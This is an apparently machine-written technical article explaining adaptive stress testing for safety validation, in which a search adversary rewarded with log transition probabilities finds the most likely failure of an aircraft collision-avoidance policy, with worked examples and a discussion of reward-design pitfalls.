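# Finding the most likely failure of a decision policy by rewarding an adversary with log transition probabilities

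## Policies, models and rare failures

Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding the most likely way an automated decision-making system can fail. The system runs in a simulator and makes its own decisions, while a search algorithm called the adversary controls chance events such as wind, sensor noise and the behaviour of other people. The adversary receives a higher reward for more probable choices and a penalty if the run ends without a failure, so the run with the highest reward is the most probable failure in the simulator. The method suits systems whose failures are serious and rare, such as software that prevents aircraft collisions or drives a car.

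Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer, Ole Mengshoel, Guillaume Brat and Michael Owen introduced the method at an avionics conference in September 2015, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) gave a longer account in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, which the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published in 2020. Kochenderfer, Tim Wheeler and Kyle Wray covered the method in *Policy Validation*, a chapter of their 2022 textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making*. The chapter uses a head-on encounter between two aircraft, a problem small enough to write down in full.

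### The model and the policy

An intruder aircraft approaches ours head-on at a constant closing speed. Software on our aircraft must decide, second by second, whether to tell the pilot to climb, descend or do nothing. A warning that comes too late leads to a collision, and needless warnings are a nuisance.

The usual model for this kind of problem is a Markov decision process. *Exact Solution Methods*, an earlier chapter of the same textbook, defines it with five components. The right-hand column below gives their values for the encounter, taken from the book's *Aircraft Collision Avoidance* problem description and its *Problems* appendix.

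| Component | Meaning | In the aircraft encounter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States | What the model records about the situation at one moment | Altitude h relative to the intruder, vertical rate ḣ, the previous advisory, and the time t_col left until the aircraft meet |
| Actions | The choices open to the decision-maker | No advisory, descend at 5 m/s, climb at 5 m/s |
| Transition model T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and action | Mostly fixed by the physics, plus a random acceleration each second |
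| Reward R | A number that scores each step | −1 for a collision, −0.01 for a change of advisory |
| Discount factor γ | A weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards | 1, so later rewards count in full |

The transition model T(s' | s, a) gives the probability of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The state therefore has to include the previous advisory, because the penalty for changing an advisory depends on the previous one.

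Each step lasts one second, and altitude changes by the current vertical rate. The aircraft accelerates towards the vertical rate in the advisory by at most 1 m/s², and a random acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s² is added with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. If our aircraft is flying level and the software commands a climb, the response to the advisory adds 1 m/s, so after one second the vertical rate is −1, 1 or 3 m/s, with those same probabilities. The random acceleration can be twice as large as the aircraft's maximum response, so a long enough run of downward accelerations can keep the aircraft descending throughout a climb advisory.

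A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, usually written π(s). The textbook compares two. The simple policy issues an advisory when the aircraft are within 50 m of each other in altitude and less than 30 seconds apart. The advisory is to climb if our aircraft is the higher one and to descend otherwise. The optimal policy comes from dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment the aircraft meet and computes the best action for every state on a grid. The simple policy is much more dangerous, partly because it ignores the vertical rate.

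An "optimal" policy is the best one under this model and these penalties, but it is not necessarily safe from every state. If the encounter begins with only a few seconds left, the limit on acceleration makes some collisions unavoidable under any policy, so a collision in simulation is not by itself evidence that the policy is badly designed.

### The probability of a run

A trajectory τ is one run of the system, the sequence of states and actions s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on. To get its probability, multiply the probability b(s₁) of the starting state by the probability of every transition that follows:

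P(τ) = b(s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × T(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

The policy is a fixed rule, so the state determines the action and the actions add no factors to the probability of a run. All the uncertainty in a run comes from its starting state and the random outcome of each step.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, which gives

log P(τ) = log b(s₁) + log T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) + log T(s₃ | s₂, a₂) + …

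This sum is the log-likelihood of the trajectory. A larger probability always has a larger logarithm, so the two formulas rank trajectories in the same order.

In an encounter that starts 40 seconds out, a run with zero random acceleration in every second has probability 0.5⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³, ignoring the probability of the starting state. If chance pushes the aircraft down every second, the probability is 0.25⁴⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁵. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −27.7 and −55.5. Each second with zero acceleration subtracts 0.69 and each push subtracts 1.39, so any nonzero acceleration lowers the total by an extra 0.69, whenever in the run it happens. Logs are also easier to compute with, since products of many small factors soon become too small to store. More importantly, algorithms for Markov decision processes maximize the sum of rewards over a run, and a log-probability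 can serve directly as the reward for a step.

The first of those numbers is below one in a trillion, even though a run with no random acceleration is the most probable sequence of the 40 draws. It is that small because the probability is spread over 3⁴⁰ possible sequences, roughly 10¹⁹. The probability of one complete trajectory is useful for comparing it with another trajectory, but it is a poor guide to how often that kind of event happens.

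When the state is continuous, probability densities replace probabilities and the sum works the same way. In an exercise in *Policy Validation*, the state is a single number, and the next state is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2s + a and standard deviation 5. The starting state is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 6. The trajectory starts at 6.0, takes action 2.2, moves to 1.4, takes action 0.7 and ends at 6.0. Its log-likelihood is −11.183, the sum of −2.725 for the start, −5.805 for the first transition and −2.653 for the second. Splitting the log-likelihood this way shows which step was unusual. Here it was the first transition, where the next state of 1.4 was more than two and a half standard deviations below the mean of 14.2.

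### Why plain simulation struggles

For a problem this small, dynamic programming can compute the optimal policy's collision probability from every starting state on the grid, without any random runs. This becomes impractical when the state space is large. Formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that no failure can occur, also scales poorly, and Lee and colleagues note in the journal article that people who apply it often have to use simplified models or test only part of a system. Simulation requires only that the tester be able to draw a next state, so the simulator can contain the real software.

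The textbook therefore also runs the optimal policy 10,000 times. The runs begin 40 seconds out, from altitudes up to 200 m above or below the intruder and vertical rates up to 10 m/s in either direction. (These ranges match the axes of a later plot. The book's caption swaps them, which would give unrealistic vertical rates of up to 200 m/s.) Three of the 10,000 runs ended in a collision.

Each run scores 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The average score, 3/10,000 or 0.0003, estimates the collision probability. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.0173. Dividing this by 100, the square root of the number of runs, gives a standard error of 0.000173, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value. The relative standard error is 0.000173 divided by 0.0003, or 0.578 in the book's figures, so the typical error is more than half the size of the estimate. The usual 95%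 confidence interval runs from −0.0000394 to 0.000639. Its lower end is negative, which is impossible for a probability, and its upper end is more than double the estimate.

When failures are rare, the relative standard error is very close to 1/√k, where k is the number of failures observed. Three failures give 0.577, which explains the 0.578. The relative precision depends on how many failures the tester has seen, and safe runs add almost nothing to it. A second exercise in the chapter has a million runs and ten collisions, with a relative error of 0.316, or 1/√10. It takes a hundred times the computing effort, but the error is still a little over half as large because the system is thirty times safer. A safer system needs more runs to reach the same relative error. Bringing the error down to 0.1 takes about a hundred failures, which requires some 330,000 runs at three collisions per 10,000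 runs and ten million at one per 100,000.

In the textbook's plot, the running estimate of the collision probability jumps at each collision, then falls slowly over thousands of safe runs until the next one. The estimate of how often the policy issues an advisory settles much sooner because advisories are common.

The runs are also of little help to someone who wants to understand the failures rather than count them. Ten thousand runs have produced three examples, and nothing suggests that any of them is the most probable collision. Each run is independent, so a near miss in one isn't used to guide the next. One reason Lee and colleagues gave for their method in 2015 was that sampling encounters from a statistical model of the airspace is very inefficient when near mid-air collisions (two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically) are so rare.

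### What a tester may want to know

The tester has to define what counts as a failure before looking for one. In the textbook problem, it is an altitude difference of less than 50 m when the aircraft meet. A failure can also be a property of the whole run. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a vehicle that must come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the first 100 seconds. The tester can detect a violation of this rule only by checking all the states in that period.

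F denotes the set of all trajectories that end in failure. Corso and his co-authors distinguish three tasks that are easy to confuse but have quite different answers.

Falsification is the search for any trajectory in F, however improbable. One example proves that the system can fail. Finding none proves much less, and a Stanford AI Lab article on these methods lists as an open problem how sure a tester can then be that the system is safe. When the environment is random, a failure nearly always exists. In the encounter problem, random accelerations that oppose the advisory every second will defeat almost any policy. An engineer learns little from an unavoidable failure, such as the one Lee and colleagues describe, in which an oncoming car swerves into our lane at the last moment.

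Failure probability estimation estimates how often the system fails overall, which is the sum of P(τ) over every trajectory in F. This is the number that matters most when an authority decides whether to accept a system. The 10,000 runs above were an attempt to estimate it. Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it draws more of them from dangerous conditions and then corrects for the oversampling. In a harder version of the encounter that begins 20 seconds out, it produced 939 collisions, while direct sampling produced 246 from the same number of runs.

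Most-likely failure analysis asks for the one trajectory in F with the highest probability:

τ* = the trajectory in F that maximises P(τ)

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, τ*. The answer is a single concrete run that an engineer can replay. Falsification might return a far-fetched failure, whereas this search passes over such failures whenever a more probable one exists. Its answer depends on the transition model in a way that falsification does not, since a model with different probabilities can change which failure is most likely. It also does not give the overall failure probability, which is a sum over all failures, because τ* contributes only one term.

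Corso and colleagues state the same problem in terms of disturbances, the random inputs that the environment feeds into a run. In the encounter, these are the 40 random accelerations. Given the starting state and the policy, the accelerations determine everything else that happens, so finding the most likely failure from that state means finding the most probable sequence of accelerations that ends in a collision.

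## Rewriting the reward so that the best run is the most likely failure

A tester can turn the search for τ* into a second Markov decision process in which the adversary makes the decisions. The tester needs rewards that give the most likely failure the highest total. *Policy Validation* gives two reward formulas. The tester can use the first to weigh harm against probability and the second to search only for failures.

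### The adversary's problem

The adversary's problem has the same states as the original one. In state s, the policy under test picks its action π(s), and the adversary then picks the next state. The adversary's actions are therefore states, and its transitions are deterministic because the system always moves to the state it picks.

When our aircraft is flying level and the policy commands a climb, for example, the adversary chooses whether the vertical rate one second later is −1, 1 or 3 m/s. The probabilities of these outcomes affect only its reward. The adversary can also choose a state that the original model rules out, such as one in which the aircraft is suddenly 100 m higher, so the reward has to make such a choice worthless.

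The tester wants to know how an existing policy fails. The policy is fixed and doesn't adapt to the adversary, so this isn't a two-player game. Robust dynamic programming, another technique in the same chapter, instead computes a new policy to handle the worst of several transition models.

The textbook's code for the conversion stores a reward for every pair of states and a transition probability for every triple of states. With a thousand states, the transition table has a billion entries, almost all of them zero. A search program can avoid both tables by calculating a transition's reward only when it tries that transition.

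### Weighing harm against probability

The textbook's general reward is

R′(s, a) = λ log T(a | s, π(s)) − R(s, π(s))

where a is the next state that the adversary chooses. The first term is the log-probability of the chosen transition, multiplied by a number λ ≥ 0. The second term subtracts the original reward, so the adversary gains whatever the policy loses. Over a whole run, the adversary's total is the negative of the policy's total reward plus λ times the log-likelihood of the run, leaving aside the starting state.

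When λ is close to zero, the reward barely penalizes improbable transitions, so the best run is the most harmful one the model allows, however improbable. If λ is very large instead, harm has little effect on the reward, and the best run is the most probable one, whether or not it ends in failure. At λ = 0, the reward is undefined for impossible transitions, because it multiplies zero by their log-probability, −∞. A program that treated this product as zero would let the adversary jump straight to a collision.

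In the aircraft encounter, a collision lowers the policy's reward by 1, and each random push lowers the adversary's reward by 0.69λ more than a second without acceleration does. With λ = 0.1, the adversary gets more reward from causing a collision than from not pushing if the collision takes at most 14 pushes, but with λ above 1.44, it gets less even if the collision takes only one.

At λ = 0.01, the reward for a collision outweighs the penalty for any number of pushes that fit into 40 seconds, but the reward for much lesser harm can also outweigh the penalty for a push. A push that causes one extra change of advisory adds 0.01 to the adversary's reward and subtracts only 0.0069. The best run may therefore contain unlikely pushes whose only effect is to make the advisory change back and forth.

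For any positive λ, no run at least as probable as the best run gives the policy a lower total reward. Such a run would score at least as well for probability and better for harm, so it would outscore the best run, which is impossible. The tester must choose λ before knowing how probable the resulting run will be.

Corso and colleagues give a similar weighted objective, but with the probability of the run where the textbook uses its logarithm. This makes λ hard to set for long runs. Even the most probable sequence of accelerations in the encounter has a probability of about 10⁻¹², so λ would need to be enormous to have any effect. Unlike a sum of logarithms, a product of probabilities also doesn't split into separate rewards for each step.

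### A reward for failures only

To find τ*, the textbook replaces the general reward with three cases:

- R′(s, a) = −∞ if s is terminal and not a failure
- R′(s, a) = 0 if s is terminal and a failure
- R′(s, a) = log T(a | s, π(s)) otherwise

The adversary receives the log-probability of each transition until the run ends in a terminal state. It then receives nothing more if there was a collision, and an infinite penalty otherwise. The original reward R no longer appears, so the adversary gains nothing from a change of advisory unless it helps cause a collision.

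Lee and colleagues used the same three cases in 2015. Their formula has no term for the policy because they treated the aircraft, the pilots and the avoidance software as a single random process inside the simulator. They also assumed that a terminal state repeats forever with probability 1 and adds no further reward. Every reward is then zero or negative, and a total of zero is possible only if the failure is certain.

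The failure reward is a limiting case of the general reward. Suppose the original reward is −1 for a failure and 0 for everything else. Dividing the adversary's total reward by λ gives the log-likelihood of the run plus a bonus of 1/λ for a failure. This bonus is equivalent to a penalty of 1/λ for not failing, which grows without limit as λ approaches zero. On large problems, testers usually use a finite penalty instead, so that runs that come closer to failure score better.

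### Why the maximum is the most likely failure

Take a fixed starting state s₁ and a run that ends in state sₙ. Each sequence of choices by the adversary produces exactly one run, and the adversary can produce every run that is possible under the policy. If sₙ is a failure, the total reward is

log T(s₂ | s₁, π(s₁)) + … + log T(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, π(sₙ₋₁)) + 0

which is the logarithm of the probability of the run, given its start. If sₙ is not a failure, the total is −∞.

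Suppose at least one failure is possible from s₁. The total for that run is finite, so it is higher than the total for any run that ends safely or contains an impossible transition. The best run must therefore be a possible failure. The total for a possible failure is the logarithm of its probability, so the best run is the most probable failure, τ*.

If no failure is possible from s₁, every run scores −∞. So if an exact solver returns −∞, the policy can't fail from s₁ under the model. A solver that samples only some of the runs may return −∞ because it missed a failure.

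*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes the same resulting order, in which even a very improbable failure ranks above every safe run, and probability matters only when comparing failures.

The journal article by Lee and colleagues contains a small error in its version of this proof. The article uses a finite bonus for failure and a finite penalty for a safe ending. In the last line, it replaces the sum of log-probabilities with the product of the probabilities, citing the convexity of the logarithm. The replacement depends instead on the logarithm being increasing, which preserves the order only among runs that end with the same bonus or penalty.

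For example, suppose failing is worth 5 more than ending safely, a failure has probability 10⁻⁶, and a safe run has probability 0.5. With logarithms, the safe run scores higher, at −0.7 against −8.8 for the failure. With the probabilities themselves, the failure scores higher, at just over 5 against 0.5. The article's conclusion still holds if the gap between the bonus and the penalty is large enough, a condition the article states.

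### The shortest path to a failure

Reversing the sign of the step reward gives −log T, which is never negative and can be treated as a length. A transition with probability 1 has length 0, one with probability 0.5 has length 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has length 4.61. If each state is a place on a map and each possible transition is a one-way road of this length, the most likely failure is the shortest route from the start to any failure state.

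Han, Katoen and Damman (2009) proved this equivalence in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, six years before adaptive stress testing appeared. Probabilistic model checking is a branch of formal verification that tests claims such as "the probability of reaching an error is at most 0.01" against an exact model. When a claim is false, an engineer wants to see how errors arise, and the most probable path to an error is the strongest single piece of evidence. Their basic model is a Markov chain, which has random transitions but no actions. Fixing the policy turns a Markov decision process into a Markov chain, so their result applies here.

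If runs can be of any length, Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard route-finding method, gives the exact answer. No step has a negative weight, so going round a loop can never lower a route's total weight. A tight limit on the number of steps makes the algorithm unreliable, because it keeps only the route with the lowest total weight to each state, and that route may leave too few steps for the rest of the run.

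For this case Han and colleagues use the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds the best routes of at most one step, then of at most two, and so on up to the limit. Its running time is proportional to the number of steps times the number of possible transitions. They note that the Viterbi algorithm, common in speech recognition, solves the same problem using probabilities directly. They also extend the method to find the second, third and later most probable paths. The most probable path may not be unique, and in one of their small examples two paths tie with a probability of 0.2.

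### A three-step example

In a simplified encounter, the separation between two aircraft has four levels, from 3 (far apart) down to 0 (a failure, which ends the run). The run starts at level 2 and lasts at most three steps. At level 1, the policy manoeuvres to avoid the other aircraft, so the separation is very likely to increase.

| Current level | Down one level | Stay | Up one level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
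| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | not possible |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 |

Let Vₖ(s) be the highest total that the adversary can still collect from level s with k steps left. At level 0 the run has already failed, so Vₖ(0) = 0 for every k. At the other levels V₀(s) = −∞, because time has run out without a failure. The remaining values follow from

Vₖ(s) = the largest value of log T(s′ | s, π(s)) + Vₖ₋₁(s′) over all next levels s′

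With one step left, only level 1 can lead to a failure, and its value is log 0.05 = −2.996. With two steps left, level 2 can lead to a failure through level 1, so its value is log 0.2 − 2.996 = −4.605. The value of level 1 remains −2.996 with two steps left, because failing at once scores higher than staying for a step and then failing, which scores −4.893.

| Steps left | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
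| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| 1 | 0 | −2.996 | −∞ | −∞ |
| 2 | 0 | −2.996 | −4.605 | −∞ |
| 3 | 0 | −2.996 | −4.605 | −6.215 |

At the start, level 2 with three steps left, the adversary has three choices:

- Down to level 1: −1.609 − 2.996 = −4.605
- Stay at level 2: −0.693 − 4.605 = −5.298
- Up to level 3: −∞, because two steps are too few to get from there to level 0

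The best choice is to move down from level 2 and again from level 1, so the most likely failure is the run 2-1-0. The problem is small enough to check this by listing every failing run.

| Failing run | Probability | Log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-1-0 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 | −4.605 |
| 2-2-1-0 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.005 | −5.298 |
| 2-1-1-0 | 0.2 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0015 | −6.502 |

In the same example, the best run under the general reward depends on λ. Suppose the policy's reward is −1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The most probable run overall is 2-3-3-3, with probability 0.192 and log-probability −1.650. The failure 2-1-0 has a log-probability 2.955 lower, so it earns the adversary more than 2-3-3-3 only if 2.955λ is less than 1. For any positive λ below 0.338, the best run is therefore 2-1-0, as with the failure reward. Above 0.338, it is 2-3-3-3, which is not a failure, so the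 tester learns nothing about failures.

### Conditions for the result

The adversary's rewards must not be discounted. In their journal article, Lee and colleagues set the discount factor to 1 so that the rewards account properly for the likelihood of each transition. The textbook's conversion code copies the factor from the original problem. This is correct for the aircraft encounter, where the factor is 1, but not for the many decision problems that use a factor below 1.

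With a discount of 0.8, the second step in the example counts for 0.8 of its log-probability and the third for 0.64. The two leading runs now score

- 2-1-0: −1.609 + 0.8 × (−2.996) = −4.006
- 2-2-1-0: −0.693 + 0.8 × (−1.609) + 0.64 × (−2.996) = −3.898

The search returns 2-2-1-0, which is half as probable as 2-1-0. Discounting reduces the penalty for an improbable step more the later the step happens, so the adversary gets a higher return by waiting before it makes the unlikely moves.

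The error can grow with the length of the run. At a discount of 0.9, the three-step search still gives the right answer, but if the run may last 14 steps, the search returns a run that climbs to level 3, stays there for ten steps and then drops straight to level 0. That run has a probability of about 0.000064, compared with 0.01 for the run 2-1-0.

Every run must also end. If a safe state repeats with probability 1 and the tester hasn't marked it as terminal, the adversary can stay there forever for a total of zero, which is higher than the total for any failure with probability below 1. A limit on the number of steps prevents this. The number of steps left then becomes part of the state, so the recursion above needs a separate row for each value of k.

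An impossible transition has to score −∞. Programmers sometimes replace a probability of zero with a tiny number to avoid infinities. If that number is 10⁻¹⁰, an impossible jump lowers the adversary's log-likelihood score by only 23. In the aircraft encounter, 40 ordinary seconds lower the score by 27.7, so the best run could easily include such a jump.

The result so far assumes a fixed starting state. If the adversary can also choose the starting state, the tester has to add that state's log-probability, log b(s₁), to the total. Suppose runs in the example start at level 2 with probability 0.9 and at level 1 with probability 0.1. The failure 2-1-0 then has probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the failure 1-0 has probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Without the extra term, the search would return 1-0 because 0.05 is larger than 0.01, even if only one run in a million started at level 1.

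The sum of logarithms also relies on the Markov assumption, as *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) explains. For example, if the software under test keeps earlier sensor readings in memory, the state has to include that memory.

The same applies to failures that depend on a whole run. Suppose the tester in the example also counts two moments in a row at separation level 1 as a failure. The tester can't tell from the current level whether the aircraft have just arrived at level 1 or were already there. The tester can add a yes-or-no record of whether the previous level was 1, and mark the state "level 1, previously level 1" as a failure. The most likely failure is then 2-1-1, with probability 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03.

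Enlarging the state makes the search bigger. For the vehicle that must come within 10 feet of its goal during the first 100 seconds, the state needs a clock and a record of whether the vehicle has got there yet. With one-second steps, this creates about two hundred copies of each original state. *Policy Validation* says that this approach works for many failures that a tester can define in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events.

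### When the adversary chooses disturbances

In a large simulator, the tester often has no formula for T(s′ | s, a), since the next state may come out of thousands of lines of code. But the tester does have a model of each random input, such as the wind, the sensor noise or the movement of a pedestrian. In the journal article by Lee and colleagues, the adversary therefore chooses a disturbance x, and the simulator computes the next state from it. The step reward becomes log p(x | s), where p(x | s) is the probability density of that disturbance in state s.

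The same proof works with p(x | s) in place of T. The best run is now the failure whose sequence of disturbances has the highest density. In the aircraft encounter, the two versions give the same result because each of the three random accelerations has its own probability and leads to a different next state.

Rewards based on states and rewards based on disturbances can rank transitions differently when several disturbances lead to the same state. If a gust and a pilot error each have a probability of 0.1 and both cause the same loss of altitude, the transition has probability 0.2. An adversary that chooses states receives log 0.2, while one that chooses disturbances receives log 0.1. A different transition with a single cause of probability 0.15 would therefore earn less than this one when the adversary chooses states, but more when it chooses disturbances.

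For continuous disturbances, the reward uses the logarithm of a probability density. A density has to be multiplied by a width, such as a range of speeds or positions, to give a probability, so it can be greater than 1 and its logarithm can be positive. For example, normally distributed sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m has a peak density of 3.99 per metre, so a step with zero noise earns the adversary a reward of 1.38. Zero is then no longer the highest possible total, and a run may improve its score just by lasting longer. In the shortest-path version, some roads have negative lengths, which Dijkstra's algorithm can't handle.

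The values also depend on the unit of measurement. If the tester records the same noise in millimetres, the peak density is 0.00399 per millimetre, and every step scores 6.91 less than it did in metres. Two runs of equal length lose the same amount, so their comparison is unaffected, but the change of unit can alter which run scores higher when the lengths differ. Suppose one failure takes two steps with noise of two standard deviations each, and another takes five steps with noise of one standard deviation each.

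| Failure | Total reward, noise in metres | Total reward, noise in millimetres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two steps, two standard deviations each | −1.23 | −15.05 |
| Five steps, one standard deviation each | 4.42 | −30.12 |

The five-step failure wins in metres and the two-step failure wins in millimetres, although nothing about the system has changed.

One way to avoid this is to measure how unusual each disturbance is, as Koren and colleagues do in an example with a car and a pedestrian at a crosswalk. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which has no unit. For a single variable, it is the number of standard deviations from the mean, and it also works for several variables. However, the log-density of a normal distribution falls with the square of this distance, so adding up unsquared distances can favor a less likely run. For example, two steps with deviations of 3 and 0 have a smaller total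 distance than two steps with deviations of 2 and 2, but the second pair is about 1.65 times as likely because its squares add up to 8 rather than 9.

The reward formula printed in the paper puts a minus sign in front of the step reward. This is correct when the step reward is a distance, since larger deviations should score worse. But the paper recommends a step reward proportional to the log-probability, and the minus sign would then give the adversary more reward for less likely disturbances. A tester who uses log-probabilities has to leave the minus sign out.

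*Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) describes the solution as the mode of the failure density, the point where the density of disturbances that cause a failure is highest. The position of a mode depends on the variable the tester uses, so a nonlinear change of variable can alter the answer even when all runs have the same length.

In one hypothetical case, a car hits any pedestrian who crosses a 6 m road at 1.0 m/s or slower, or at 2.1 m/s or faster. Walking speeds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1.5 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s. Probability density is highest at 1.0 m/s among the slow failures and at 2.1 m/s among the fast ones. A tester could describe the same pedestrians equally well by their crossing time.

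| | Slow failure (1.0 m/s, or 6.0 s) | Fast failure (2.1 m/s, or 2.9 s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Density of the walking speed, per m/s | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Density of the crossing time, per second | 0.055 | 0.132 |

The most likely failure is a slow pedestrian if the adversary chooses the speed, and a fast one if it chooses the crossing time. The result changes because equal steps in speed don't correspond to equal steps in time. Near 2.1 m/s, a small range of speeds covers a very short range of times, which raises the density per second. In both descriptions, the slow group has a probability of 4.8% and the fast group 2.3%. A tester who reports a most likely failure from a continuous model therefore has to state which variables the adversary controlled, and in which units if the runs differ in length.

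## Searching large problems with Monte Carlo tree search

The table of values in the three-step example gives an exact answer because it covers every separation level at every step. A simulator that contains real avoidance software has far too many states for a table, and some of the software's state may be hidden. Testers therefore run the simulator many times and use the scores of earlier runs to decide what to try next. Lee and colleagues chose Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a planning method then best known for its success in the board game Go. They first had to change the reward, because an infinite penalty gives a sampling method almost no information.

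### Replacing the infinite penalty

The failure reward gives every run without a collision a score of −∞, whether the two aircraft miss each other by 110 feet or five miles. Suppose a collision requires a downward push in each of ten particular seconds, and each push has a probability of 0.25. About one random run in a million contains all ten. A run with nine scores no better than a run with none, so the search can't build up the sequence gradually. In 2015 Lee and colleagues wrote that with this reward their algorithm was "largely just using Monte Carlo" to look for failures.

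The infinity also disrupts MCTS, which compares choices by the average score of the runs that used them. A single safe run makes an average −∞, and no later failure can raise it. On a computer, the next update may subtract −∞ from −∞, which is undefined.

Lee and colleagues replaced the infinite penalty with one that depends on how close the run came to a failure. In the journal article, Lee and colleagues write the reward as

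- R(s, x) = R_E if s is terminal and a failure
- R(s, x) = −d if s is terminal and not a failure
- R(s, x) = log p(x | s) otherwise

R_E is a constant of zero or more, and d is the miss distance, which the tester defines. For aircraft, the article uses the straight-line distance between the two at their closest point. If distances are in feet, a miss of 500 feet scores 4,500 more than an equally probable miss of 5,000 feet, which steers the search toward runs like the first. If the tester has no such measure, the article suggests a large constant penalty, which keeps the averages finite but doesn't guide the search until it finds a failure.

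Koren and colleagues use a similar reward, with 0 for a failure and −α − βf(s) for a safe ending, where f(s) measures the distance from failure. For a cart that has to balance a pole, they set α to 10,000 and β to 1,000. For a car at a crosswalk, both constants are ten times larger, but they are printed with minus signs that would turn the penalty into a reward. Koren and colleagues also list an infinite penalty and no distance term for the aircraft tests, but Lee and colleagues, who ran those tests, wrote that they used the miss distance in all of them.

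The choice of distance affects which paths the search explores. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) has separate horizontal and vertical limits, of 500 and 100 feet, so the journal article's statement that the straight-line distance reaches its minimum at an NMAC is not quite right. Two aircraft that pass 490 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet apart vertically have an NMAC at a distance of 498 feet, but there is no NMAC if one passes 110 feet directly above the other. Every failure receives R_E whatever its distance, so the mismatch doesn't change the ranking of failures. It can, however, draw the search towards passes directly overhead when a small change in altitude somewhere else would have caused an NMAC.

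### When the best run is still a failure

With finite terminal rewards, a failure no longer beats every safe run automatically. A failure τ now scores log P(τ) + R_E, and a safe run σ scores log P(σ) − d(σ), taking the starting state as fixed. The most likely failure τ* therefore has the highest score only if every safe run satisfies

R_E + d(σ) > log P(σ) − log P(τ*)

In other words, a safe run can outscore τ* only if it is more than e^(R_E + d) times as probable.

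In the three-step separation example, let R_E be 0 and let d be w times the closest separation level in the run. The most likely failure, 2-1-0, has probability 0.01 and scores −4.605 for any w. The most likely safe run, 2-3-3-3, has probability 0.192 and never gets closer than level 2, so its penalty is 2w. It scores below the failure when w exceeds 1.48, which is half the logarithm of 19.2.

Near misses require a larger weight. The runs 2-1-2-2 and 2-2-1-2 reach level 1 and escape, each with probability 0.08. Their penalty is only w, so w must be greater than log 8, or 2.08.

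| Run | Probability | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 1.5 | Score at w = 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-3-3-3 (safe) | 0.192 | −2.650 | −4.650 | −6.650 |
| 2-1-2-2 (near miss) | 0.08 | −3.026 | −4.026 | −5.026 |
| 2-1-0 (failure) | 0.01 | −4.605 | −4.605 | −4.605 |

At w = 1.5, a tester who compared the failure only with the most probable safe run would conclude that the penalty is large enough, but an exact solver would return a near miss. The problem is worse with a well-designed avoidance system because its near misses are much more probable than its failures.

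The journal article mistakenly replaces the sum of logarithms with a product, which would give a very different condition here, since any w above 0.091 would put 2-1-0 first. All failures receive the same R_E whatever the penalty, so they stay correctly ranked by likelihood. Any failure that an exact solver returns is therefore the most likely one, even if the penalty is badly chosen. The only error that too small a penalty can cause is that the solver returns a safe run.

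The units of distance matter for the same reason. With R_E = 0 and distances in feet, a pass 100 feet directly overhead loses 100 points, so it outscores the most likely failure only if it is about 10⁴³ times as probable. With distances in nautical miles, the same pass loses 0.016 points and needs to be only 1.7% more probable.

For a model with discrete probabilities, the tester can choose an R_E that is certain to be large enough. No safe run has a log-probability above zero, so any R_E greater than −log P(τ) works, where τ is any failure the tester already knows. In the 40-second aircraft encounter, every run has a log-likelihood of at least −55.5, so setting R_E = 56 before the search guarantees that every failure scores above every safe run. Log-likelihoods have no such limits when disturbances are continuous, because densities can exceed 1 or be arbitrarily small.

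Corso and colleagues give another scheme that avoids the condition. A safe run receives a cost that depends only on how close it came to failure, and a failing run receives the negative of its probability. If the cost of a safe run is never negative, every failure has a lower cost than every safe run. Probability has no influence until the search finds a failure, so the search may concentrate on very unlikely near misses. The survey also presents the stepwise reward of adaptive stress testing as a cost to be minimized but does not change the sign of log p, so a program that followed the formula literally would look for improbable disturbances.

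Some testers also reward the adversary for progress during a run. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) adds d(s) − d(s′) to the reward for each step, where d is the distance to a collision, so the added term is positive when the vehicle gets closer to one. The paper cites a theorem that additions of this form leave the best policy unchanged. Over a run, the added terms sum to the starting distance minus the final distance, so the order of the runs is unchanged only if every run ends at the same distance.

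Moss and colleagues measure distance between the centres of the vehicles, which varies with the type of collision. A rear-end collision might leave the centres 4.5 m apart and a side impact 2 m. With distances in metres, the rear-end collision would have to be about 12 times as probable to score the same. Setting d to zero at the end of every run removes this bias. The remaining distance terms then add the same amount to every choice at a given point, so they don't affect a tree search that scores complete runs. They can still help methods that learn from individual steps, such as training a neural network to choose disturbances.

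### How the tree grows

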